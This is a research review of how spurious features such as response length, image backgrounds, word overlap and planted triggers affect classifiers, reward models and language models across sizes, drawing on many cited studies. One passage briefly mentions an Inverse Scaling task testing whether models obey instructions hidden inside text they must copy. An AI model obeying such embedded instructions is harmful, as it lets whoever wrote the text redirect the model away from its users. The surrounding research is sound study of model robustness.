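A network that does badly on minority examples may still have learned the intended feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the last layer of image networks, using equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy was then 85% on CelebA with a network that had not been pretrained, and 88.7% on Waterbirds with a pretrained network that had never been fine-tuned on those images. The networks could already detect the intended features, so much of the problem was that the last layer relied too heavily on the spurious ones.

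Ordinary reward-model training most resembles the setting of Pham and colleagues, because the standard loss counts all preference pairs equally. Class balancing has no direct equivalent, because either response in a pair can come first, which automatically balances the two possible answers. For length, the minority group is the 42% of pairs in which the shorter response won, far larger than the 1% groups in the image experiments. Extra capacity should therefore do less harm than it did to the upweighted image models, at least where the spurious feature is length.

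### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization in reward models directly. A model can get a training pair right because it memorized the pair or because other pairs taught it the relevant rule, and its training accuracy can't distinguish the two. Counterfactual memorization separates them by comparing models that trained on a pair with models that didn't:

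counterfactual memorization = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair left out)

Each term is an average over several trained models. Suppose models trained on a pair give the preferred response a 95% chance of winning, and models trained without that pair give it 35%. The pair's score is 0.60, so predicting the preferred response correctly depends heavily on training on that pair. If the second group gives it 90%, the score is only 0.05, because the models could learn nearly all they needed from the other pairs.

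The researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained one reward model on each subset. Every pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. Each subset included either all of a user's judgements or none, so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair from the same person. The reward models started from a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model, and training adjusted about 22 million added parameters.

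One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs. People in 38 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The researchers used the English-language part of the other dataset, Community Alignment, which has about 137,000 pairs. All of its responses came from a single language model, and users chose the best of four. After training, the researchers described each pair by properties such as length, politeness and author, and fitted a small network to predict the pair's memorization score from these properties. They also estimated how much each property contributed to the predictions.

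One of the strongest predictors was how clearly people preferred one response, which the researchers estimated for Community Alignment from different users' choices on the same prompt. Training on clear-cut pairs made models much more confident on those pairs but hardly better on clear-cut pairs they hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think a good reward model should learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. Part of the effect on PRISM could come from the training loss, which included the gap between the two ratings, but the pattern was the same on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

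In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models weren't given this information, but their scores ranked the language models in nearly the same order as the human raters did. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when a usually unpopular model had written the better response. Training on such pairs removed much of the difference. Sagawa and colleagues described the same pattern in images, where a model learns a rule that usually works and memorizes the exceptions. Authorship has some bearing on quality, since better models write better answers more often, but a reward model that learns to recognize their style could also reward a bad answer written in that style.

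How raters were recruited mattered in Community Alignment. Reward models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, and much better after training on those pairs. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain this. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The reward models appear to have learned something about this group from its prompts and preferences, and it's hard to see how that would help them judge other users' preferences.

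The models did well on unseen pairs when the preferred response was longer or more complex, so those pairs needed little memorization. They had to memorize pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, including some in which it was a single word. They also generalized easily to responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases in which people preferred a refusal. These memorized exceptions would offer little protection when training a policy against such a model, because the policy would produce new responses.

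These findings are associations, because the researchers did not change any property to see whether memorization changed with it. Each pair's score is also noisy, because the pair was absent from only five training runs. Together, the properties explained only 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

### How memorization grows with model size

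Larger language models memorize more text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, prompted 20 models from six families with 32 tokens of a passage from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. In every family, the share of passages reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Larger models also memorized passages made of rarer tokens. But the memorization rate differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, mostly because of their training data, so size is a poor predictor of how much models from different families have memorized.

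Memorizing which response won a comparison takes far less information than memorizing a passage well enough to reproduce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and estimated that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized individual examples until the data exceeded their capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

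A preference label contains at most one bit, because it records only which of two responses won. By this estimate, about 16,000 parameters could hold all 58,000 labels in PRISM. Even the smallest reward model in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, with 3 million parameters, could hold more than 100 times the 90,000 labels they used. The real requirement is higher, because a model must also recognize each pair, and a pretrained model's parameters already hold other information. But the margin is large enough that nearly every practical reward model can probably memorize its labels. If so, preference data would never fill a model's capacity and force it to generalize, and going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters wouldn't cross the threshold that separated small from large models in the image experiments.

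A direct comparison over a small range of sizes is consistent with this. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their PRISM experiment with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, using fewer training runs. The larger reward model was slightly more confident on pairs it had trained on but barely better on unseen pairs, so its counterfactual memorization was slightly higher. Tripling the size didn't noticeably reduce the memorization of exceptions or increase it much. The same properties predicted which pairs the model memorized, with authorship, clarity of preference and complexity among the strongest. The researchers treat this as a check on their main results and draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

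The number of times a reward model sees each pair may matter more. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data to study memorization. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after the first pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere on its language model, describes a more severe case, in which reward models' performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere then split training into two stages, starting with a single pass through about 4 million lower-quality examples and ending with about 350,000 better ones. When training stops early, many exceptions are only partly fitted, so they continue to counteract the length rule until training ends.

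## Whether larger pretrained models resist shortcuts in language and vision tests

A large model that already knows a good deal about language or images may learn something general from the exceptions to a spurious rule instead of memorizing them. This would explain why Pham and colleagues' larger pretrained models did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Several later experiments look at this in more detail, with spurious features in the fine-tuning data, in the prompt examples, or in the models' own written reasoning. Most of them use classification tasks without preference pairs, but the measurement resembles the one for length because it compares performance when the spurious feature points to the right answer and when it points to the wrong one.

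### Learning from rare exceptions

The test sets HANS and PAWS check whether a model works out what two sentences mean or only compares their words. In the training data of MultiNLI, which HANS accompanies, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

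PAWS does the same for a collection of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For example, "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" use exactly the same words but have different meanings.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the ordinary training data and tested them on both sets. BERT came in a base version with 110 million parameters and a large one with 340 million. RoBERTa has the same architecture but had ten times as much pretraining text. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

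| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Tripling the size of BERT added less than 2 points on ordinary MultiNLI examples but almost 9 on HANS. Pretraining on more text helped even more. On PAWS, neither change made a consistent difference, and every model stayed below 50%.

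Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a small number of training examples. Of the 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI, 727 resemble HANS in that the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. That is 0.2% of the data, a smaller share than blond men had in CelebA. They then removed the pairs that contradicted the word-overlap rule, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore let the models learn a lot from a few exceptions, but hadn't taught them to distrust word overlap in general. Without the exceptions, they relied on overlap as heavily as models with no pretraining. RoBERTa large held up slightly better than the others as exceptions became scarce.

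The Quora data also contains 247 exceptions, but these were too few for the harder distinction that PAWS requires. The HANS sentences were generated from a handful of templates and average 9 words, while the PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS soon reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. A model therefore needs more exceptions when the intended feature is harder to detect. In reward data, a short answer that is obviously better than a long one would be like a HANS example, and a long answer with one subtle error would be closer to PAWS.

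Training time also mattered. Accuracy on ordinary examples stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. This complicates the case for training reward models for a single pass. Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after the first pass, but they measured it over all pairs, so a developer who stops then may stop before the model has learned from the rarer ones. Longer training can also hurt, since accuracy on rare groups in LaBonte and colleagues' image networks rose early and then collapsed. A developer can only tell which is happening by tracking accuracy on the misleading pairs separately.

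### When size doesn't help

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests larger models on subtler spurious features. The researchers planted these features in three kinds of training data: Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, short texts labeled with an emotion, and beer reviews. In one version, the word "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. In others, a language model rewrote the reviews so that high ratings went with formal language and low ratings with casual language, or high ratings with Shakespeare's style and low ratings with Hemingway's. For the beer reviews, the models had to predict the reviewer's rating of how the beer feels in the mouth, and the researchers added a comment on the beer's smell whose rating always matched.

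Each model was then tested twice, once on data with the same pattern as the training data and once with the pattern reversed. The table gives the drop from the first test to the second in points of macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. A model that did not rely on the spurious feature would show a drop of zero.

| Spurious feature | BERT base | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
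|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Formal or casual style (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (Yelp) | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| "Honestly" (emotions) | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Comment on smell (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually relied on the spurious feature less than BERT did, but the larger Llama 2 model (13B) wasn't more robust than the smaller one. Its score dropped more than the smaller model's on eight of the 12 planted features, including both styles in the Yelp reviews, less on three and about the same on one. This is weak evidence that size itself does harm, because it compares only two sizes. The 13B model's score on the unreversed Yelp tests also ranged from 43 to 72 depending on the planted feature, so fine-tuning may have gone badly in some runs.

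Llama 3 8B is about the same size as the smaller Llama 2 model, but had better pretraining. It was more robust to some features and much less robust to others, especially formal or casual style in the Yelp reviews and comments on smell in the beer data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model picks up subtle features more easily, including spurious ones. The model also could not learn from the beer labels that only one of the comments counted, because the two ratings matched in every training example.

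The difficulty of the intended feature can reverse the effect of size. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on points in a plane. Each point had two binary properties that usually went together, and the task was to predict one of them. The other served as the spurious feature. A fraction of the training points broke the link by setting the second property independently of the first. The researchers then varied the boundary that the network had to learn:

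- With a straight boundary, networks of every size learned the intended feature. Ordinary training stayed robust until about 99% of the points followed the usual pattern.
- With a complicated but exact boundary, larger networks relied on the spurious feature less than smaller ones.
- With overlapping classes, so that no boundary using the intended feature could be free of errors, larger networks relied on the spurious feature more, especially when few points broke the link.

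The last case has the most in common with preference data. Annotators disagree, so even a perfect measure of quality can't predict every label. A large network that has learned all it can from the intended feature still makes training errors, and it can use the spurious feature to remove some of them. The similarity is limited, though, because the spurious feature in the overlapping data could sort training points almost perfectly, while predictions based on length are wrong for 42% of Anthropic's preference pairs.

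*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of large models because it used the Tülu 3 language models, whose 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions share the same fine-tuning data. That data contained accidental patterns: answers in Malay and Indonesian were short, requests with the phrase "Write a Python function" got code without any introduction, and math problems with a backstory about a character got a particular answer format. All three models learned these patterns, since adding the triggering feature to a prompt changed their behavior. The 8B model overfit to them most consistently, but there was no clear trend from 70B to 405B, so the problem largely remained after a fiftyfold increase in size. This is a weaker test than HANS because the patterns affect style more than correctness, and a model can follow them and still give good answers.

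### Backgrounds and altered images

Vision researchers have studied the same question for longer, mostly by testing whether models rely on image backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) placed objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, on other backgrounds. Choosing the worst background for each image fooled the models on 87.5% of images. More accurate models relied less on the background, according to the summary of that work in *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025).

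Fatima and colleagues found that a better model can lose its advantage when the object is hard to see. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted the objects back at different sizes, either onto their original background or onto a random one. The table shows accuracy with the object in the center for ResNet-50, an older image network, and ViT-Base, a later design with much broader pretraining on images and captions.

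| Share of image filled by object | Background | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Original | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| One quarter | Random | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| One sixteenth | Original | 38.6% | 44.8% |
| One sixteenth | Random | 8.7% | 7.2% |

ViT-Base was 5 to 6 points more accurate than the other model with the original backgrounds, but no more accurate with random ones. Both models lost most of their accuracy when the object was small and the background misleading. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found, that networks rely more on whichever feature is easier to extract, because shrinking an object makes it harder to extract without changing what it is. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

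A model can also lose accuracy on a new background for reasons other than reliance on the old one. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces a method that identifies the regions of an image behind each decision by blocking the model's access to one region at a time and measuring how much the prediction weakens. On an existing benchmark of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, got 32.1% of the usual images and 46.6% of the unusual ones wrong. Backgrounds drove only about 7% of the errors in either set, and 60% came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. When the researchers generated their own images with 20 different backgrounds for each object, accuracy fell by 24 points on average, but some classes of object lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. A benchmark score can therefore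 overstate a model's overall reliance on backgrounds and still understate it for particular classes.

Newer vision-language models still have these weaknesses. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that such models recognized objects less accurately when the objects' usual surroundings were missing, and were over ten times as likely to report an absent object when its usual surroundings were present. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on questions chosen for their misleading cues, and the best model answered 37.1% correctly. All the models tested in *OODBench* (2026) did much worse on images unlike their training data.

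None of these three tests isolates size. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) comes closer by testing four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. The researchers altered the images in a set of college-level questions and counted how often each model's answer changed. When they laid text over the image, the model with 2 billion parameters changed 25% of its answers, the 4-billion model changed 49%, and the 8-billion and 32-billion models changed 39% each.

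The smallest model's stability is not good evidence of useful robustness, because it answered only 36% of the unaltered questions correctly, and a model that makes little use of an image will also change its answer less when the image changes. On another benchmark, larger models more often changed both right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, which the researchers interpret as sharper but more fragile decisions. The result is evidence that larger models respond more to what is in an image, which can include irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that they prefer a spurious feature to the intended one.

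### Planted patterns in the prompt

A model can also pick up a spurious feature through in-context learning, in which it works out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted triggers in such examples. A typical prompt contained four reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The researchers added a neutral word, such as "movie", or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the end of the reviews with one label, then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that followed the trigger instead of judging the sentiment would therefore answer incorrectly.

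Adding the trigger only to the examples, or only to the test reviews, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding it to both changed accuracy much more, as these results on a set of film reviews show.

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop with word | Drop with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2% | 0.2 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 points | 48.1 points |
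| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 points | 21.8 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 points | 27.4 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 points | 23.6 points |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 20.6 points | 33.7 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. GPT-2 base performed at chance from the start, so its tiny drop is not evidence that it resists shortcuts. The OPT models could all do the task, but they showed no steady trend from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. The 13B model had the largest drop of the four in six of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger. On product reviews with the trigger sentence, however, it had the smallest drop, 35 points compared with 50 for the 1.3B model.

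Larger drops can also come from higher starting accuracy. But the 13B model was less accurate than the 1.3B model on the triggered reviews themselves in five of the eight combinations, despite being more accurate on every ordinary test. In those five, its greater reliance on the trigger outweighed its better ability to classify sentiment.

The models needed very little evidence to pick up a trigger. With eight examples in the prompt, planting the trigger in one caused a larger drop than planting it in four. Writing style also worked as a trigger. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists several other studies in which larger models were more prone to use shortcuts in prompts. Based on earlier work, it suggests that this happens because larger models are better at learning a new connection between inputs and labels from a few examples. The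 same ability lets them learn both the task the user meant and the accidental pattern that comes with it.

### Hindsight Neglect and the models that came later

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it attracted 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. One winner, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome.

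The prompt begins with ten solved examples. In one of them, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer given is that he made the wrong decision. In all ten examples, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so the outcome predicts the answer perfectly. In the next case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he plays and wins. The bet loses 0.94 × $50 − 0.06 × $5 = $46.70 on average, so the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision, but a model that follows the outcome will answer that he made the right one.

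The smallest models scored around 50%. Accuracy fell below chance in every model family once training compute passed about 10²² operations. According to McKenzie and colleagues, a small model guesses because it can neither work out the value of the bet nor recognize the pattern in the examples. A larger one recognizes the pattern but doesn't do the intended calculation, so it is consistently wrong. If this is correct, accuracy might recover in a still larger model that can do the calculation.

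Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect recovered in the largest versions of Google's PaLM. In OpenAI's models, it fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. When Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, most scored close to 100%, however long they reasoned. The questions had been public for two years by then, so some of these models may have seen them in training. The later models also differ in their data and training methods, so the recovery wasn't due to size alone.

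The results up to 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on the same questions. They are more useful for showing what happens when a model can recognize a spurious pattern before it can reliably do the intended task. A newer model would be in the same position on a harder task. Recovery with scale isn't guaranteed either. Another task from the contest tested whether models would obey instructions hidden in a text they had to copy, and performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

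### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can lengthen this reasoning without changing the model. Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps models ignore spurious features. In one task, they asked nine models to predict the grades of 500 students in a public dataset, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt listed facts about each student, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grade. Several of the other facts had little or no correlation with the grade.

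In the main version, the researchers set a budget for reasoning and told the models to use all of it. They counted a change as real if the typical error, the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true grades, moved by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Without any example students in the prompt, the results were:

- Predictions got worse with longer reasoning for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.
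- Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 and QwQ 32B showed no clear change.
- Qwen3-32B improved.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4's predictions of students' grades followed study time, the best predictor, fairly closely. As the model reasoned longer, its predictions followed study time less and sleep and stress more. The other models also gave too much weight to sleep and stress. Both are plausible guides to a student's grades, and a model with no examples to learn from can only use its general knowledge. Longer reasoning seems to have given plausible factors more chances to displace study time.

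Including 8 or 16 example students with their grades in the prompt corrected most of the problem. Every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning stopped making predictions worse in all of them except o3-mini. The reasoning that the researchers read suggests that the examples helped because the models looked for the most similar students among them and based their predictions on those students.

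The researchers saw a related failure on a simple counting task. The prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. In its written steps, the model often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

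In a second version of both tasks, the models chose how long to reason. The researchers collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. On the counting task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. On the grades task, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got clearly worse. This version is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since an answer may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question. The results with fixed budgets are less affected by this problem.

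These experiments don't compare different sizes of the same model. DeepSeek R1 is much larger than Qwen3-32B and did worse with longer reasoning, but the two models were trained differently, and the researchers ran R1 in a compressed form. The grades task does suggest a risk for judges that reason before giving a verdict. A judge with no example preferences is in the same position as a model that predicts grades without example students, and more reasoning could lead it to give weight to plausible but minor qualities of a response.

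### Detection, reliance and the role of exceptions

Most of these experiments measure reliance by scoring models on examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. A large drop in score means the model both detected the feature and relied on it. A small drop is ambiguous, since the model may have missed the feature or detected it and given it little weight.

Other details sometimes show whether detection or reliance changed. Even the smallest BERT model relied on word overlap, so it had clearly detected the pattern, and larger models did better on HANS because they relied on it less. On Hindsight Neglect, the smallest models couldn't use the pattern at all, so the fall in accuracy with size starts with better detection. Larger models then rely on the pattern because they have no better rule available. GPT-2 base may also have failed to detect Tang and colleagues' triggers.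 In the grades task, the prompt names every feature, so detection is the same at every length of reasoning and only reliance can change. Zhou and colleagues explain their Llama 3 results by detection, but the drops they measured can't confirm this. Qwen3-VL's changed answers don't clearly measure either detection or reliance.

Studies disagree about the effect of size largely because only some of them include examples where the shortcut fails. MultiNLI has 727 such pairs, which resemble those in HANS, and larger models made better use of them. In Tang and colleagues' prompts and in Hindsight Neglect, the spurious feature never pointed to the wrong answer, so the examples fitted the shortcut and the intended rule equally well. Larger models then had to rely on what they already knew about the task, and larger models from 2023 often followed the shortcut. Sreekumar and Boddeti's tests with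 overlapping classes fall in between, as larger networks did worst when there were few exceptions.

Preference data contains many examples where the shorter answer is preferred, so a larger pretrained reward model has a good chance of learning when a shorter answer is better. It has far fewer counterexamples to learn from when a feature, such as a particular format or a polite opening, appears in nearly every preferred response. In that case, a larger model could rely on the feature more because it is better at detecting it.

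## How reliance on length and style changes with reward-model size

To test directly whether larger reward models rely less on length, researchers can train several sizes of one language model on the same preference pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldPM* with the 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Annotators could not have labeled enough pairs for the experiment, so the researchers used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted the answer) and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced about 15 million pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as Community Alignment has. Each model saw each pair only once. Longer answers tend to get slightly more votes, which the researchers consider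 natural because a longer answer often took more effort. Length is partly informative here too.

They measured the models' loss on three kinds of test, none of them drawn from StackExchange:

- **Adversarial tests** pair a sound answer with a well-written but flawed one, which contains a planted factual error or drifts off topic. Loss fell steadily with more training data at every size, and larger models did better.
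- **Objective tests** pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, mostly in math, code and science. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7B model improved a little on two and got worse on some harder ones. The 72B model improved on all of them.
- **Subjective tests** compare the model's choices with those of people or GPT-4. More training data didn't help at any size, and the 72B model was no better than the 7B one.

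The adversarial tests are the most relevant to spurious features because the wrong answer in them is better written. But a model's loss on these tests can fall either because polish influences it less or because it detects errors better, so the researchers also measured the influence of style directly.

### Comparing the models' taste for length with the voters'

The phi coefficient is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the first is whether response A is the longer one, and the second is whether the model prefers response A. If n₁₁ counts the pairs in which both are true, n₀₀ those in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the mixed cases, then

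φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the four row and column totals).

When the two responses come in random order, φ is twice the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer response, minus one. A model that always picks the longer response has a φ of 1, and one that picks it half the time has a φ of 0. The same calculation gives the human labels in the Anthropic data a φ of 0.16, because the longer response won 58% of the time. The standard reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested on that data picked the longer response in about 65% of pairs, a φ of about 0.30.

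On held-out StackExchange pairs, Wang and colleagues found that φ tended to fall as models got larger and saw more data, but it stayed above the φ of the voters' own choices. The models therefore still favored long answers more than the voters did. The pattern was the same for Markdown formatting, such as lists and bold text, but the correlations were weaker.

The voters' φ is a better benchmark than zero, since a model that predicted every vote correctly would match it. A model that ignored length and made mistakes at random would have a lower φ. If it were 70% accurate and the voters' φ were 0.16, for example, its φ would be 0.06. A φ above the voters' means that the model wrongly picks the longer answer more often than it wrongly picks the shorter one. The cause could still be something that goes along with length, such as visible effort, rather than length itself.

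The researchers also tracked accuracy during training. Very early on, the model was already 82% accurate on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% accurate on pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first kind then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose by a similar amount each time the number of training pairs doubled.

Wang and colleagues explain this much as the Bradley-Terry gradient would suggest. Once a model ranks the majority of pairs correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from pairs that contradict the length rule, and reducing it requires features that account for both kinds of pairs. Training for a single pass probably helped, because memorizing a pair doesn't lower the loss if the model never sees that pair again. The improvement with size may therefore be smaller for reward models trained for several passes over a small dataset.

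### Why agreement with annotators didn't improve

If annotators like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that stops favoring them will agree with those annotators less, even if it judges content better. To test whether this hid an advantage of larger models, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for style. They replaced each difference in reward, D, with

R = αD + βZ,

where Z contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. They chose α and the weights β to fit the labels of the test itself. This gives every model whatever preference for style matches the annotators best, so the remaining differences between models should come mostly from content.

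With this control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the subjective tests, except that it was still slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's choices. The control made a large difference for GPT-4's labels and for crowdsourced votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, but little difference for HelpSteer2, a dataset with trained annotators and strict quality checks. The gap between adjusted and unadjusted results widened with model size and training data, as expected if larger models add less style preference of their own. More training data still didn't improve the adjusted results, and the researchers don't explain why.

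HelpSteer2 also has separate ratings for how verbose and how complex a response is. The models' loss on those ratings rose during training, which fits a declining preference for length.

The same pattern appeared when the reward models chose among 256 responses from a small language model. They chose shorter responses as reward training went on, and the 72B model chose shorter ones than the 7B model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose GPT-based judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, scores followed length so closely that the two sizes were hard to tell apart until the researchers corrected for length. A developer who evaluates reward models against labels that favor length could therefore conclude that a larger model is no improvement, or even choose the model that relies more on length.

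### Two sizes trained on ordinary preference data

Few developers train reward models on 15 million forum votes. Wang and colleagues also took 7B and 72B models that had not been trained on the StackExchange pairs and trained them on three common preference datasets, which range from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs. They published each model's accuracy with and without the style adjustment, and the difference roughly measures how much style misleads the model. The planted-error test comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. OffsetBias contains polished answers that are wrong or off topic.

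| Test | Training data | 7B | 7B, adjusted for style | 72B | 72B, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 51.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| Planted errors | UltraFeedback (100,000) | 57.4% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Planted errors | RLHFlow (800,000) | 57.0% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| OffsetBias | HelpSteer2 | 63.8% | 78.9% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
| OffsetBias | UltraFeedback | 73.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
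| OffsetBias | RLHFlow | 73.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 87.9% |

Without the adjustment, the 7B models were barely better than chance at rejecting answers with planted errors. The adjustment raised their accuracy by 23 to 26 points, but the 72B models' by only 3 to 9. After the adjustment, the two sizes were less than 4 points apart on this test. Most of the 72B models' advantage therefore came from relying less on style rather than from recognizing more errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that size reduces reliance, because the 7B and 72B models belong to the same family and learned from the same pairs.

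The adjusted figures are probably somewhat too high for both sizes. If the sound answers in a test tend to be shorter, the fitted weights will reward short answers rather than just make the model neutral about length. This raises both figures more than it changes the comparison between sizes.

Further training can also undo a model's low reliance on style. Wang and colleagues report that WorldPM scored around 90% on both tests after its StackExchange training. When they trained the 72B version further on the three ordinary datasets, it scored between 79% and 85% on planted errors, even with the style adjustment. They suggest that further training easily disrupts simple features and moves the model's performance toward whatever the new data supports.

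### Length in models trained by DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that are also policies. The researchers used open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first taught each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it on 92,000 pairs of summaries with DPO or one of two related methods.

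The researchers had each model write summaries for new posts and fitted a line relating a summary's implicit reward to its length:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + ε.

Here π is the trained model, π_ref the starting model, |y| the length of the summary y, γ the slope and ε whatever length doesn't explain. Rafailov and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in implicit reward that length accounts for. R² was higher for smaller models, with the clearest difference between the 1B model and the other two. It was also higher at every size when training kept the model closer to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, because it is small or because it has little room to change, relies on the simplest features. The early stage of WorldPM's training looked similar, in that the models learned the length rule before they had learned much about the exceptions.

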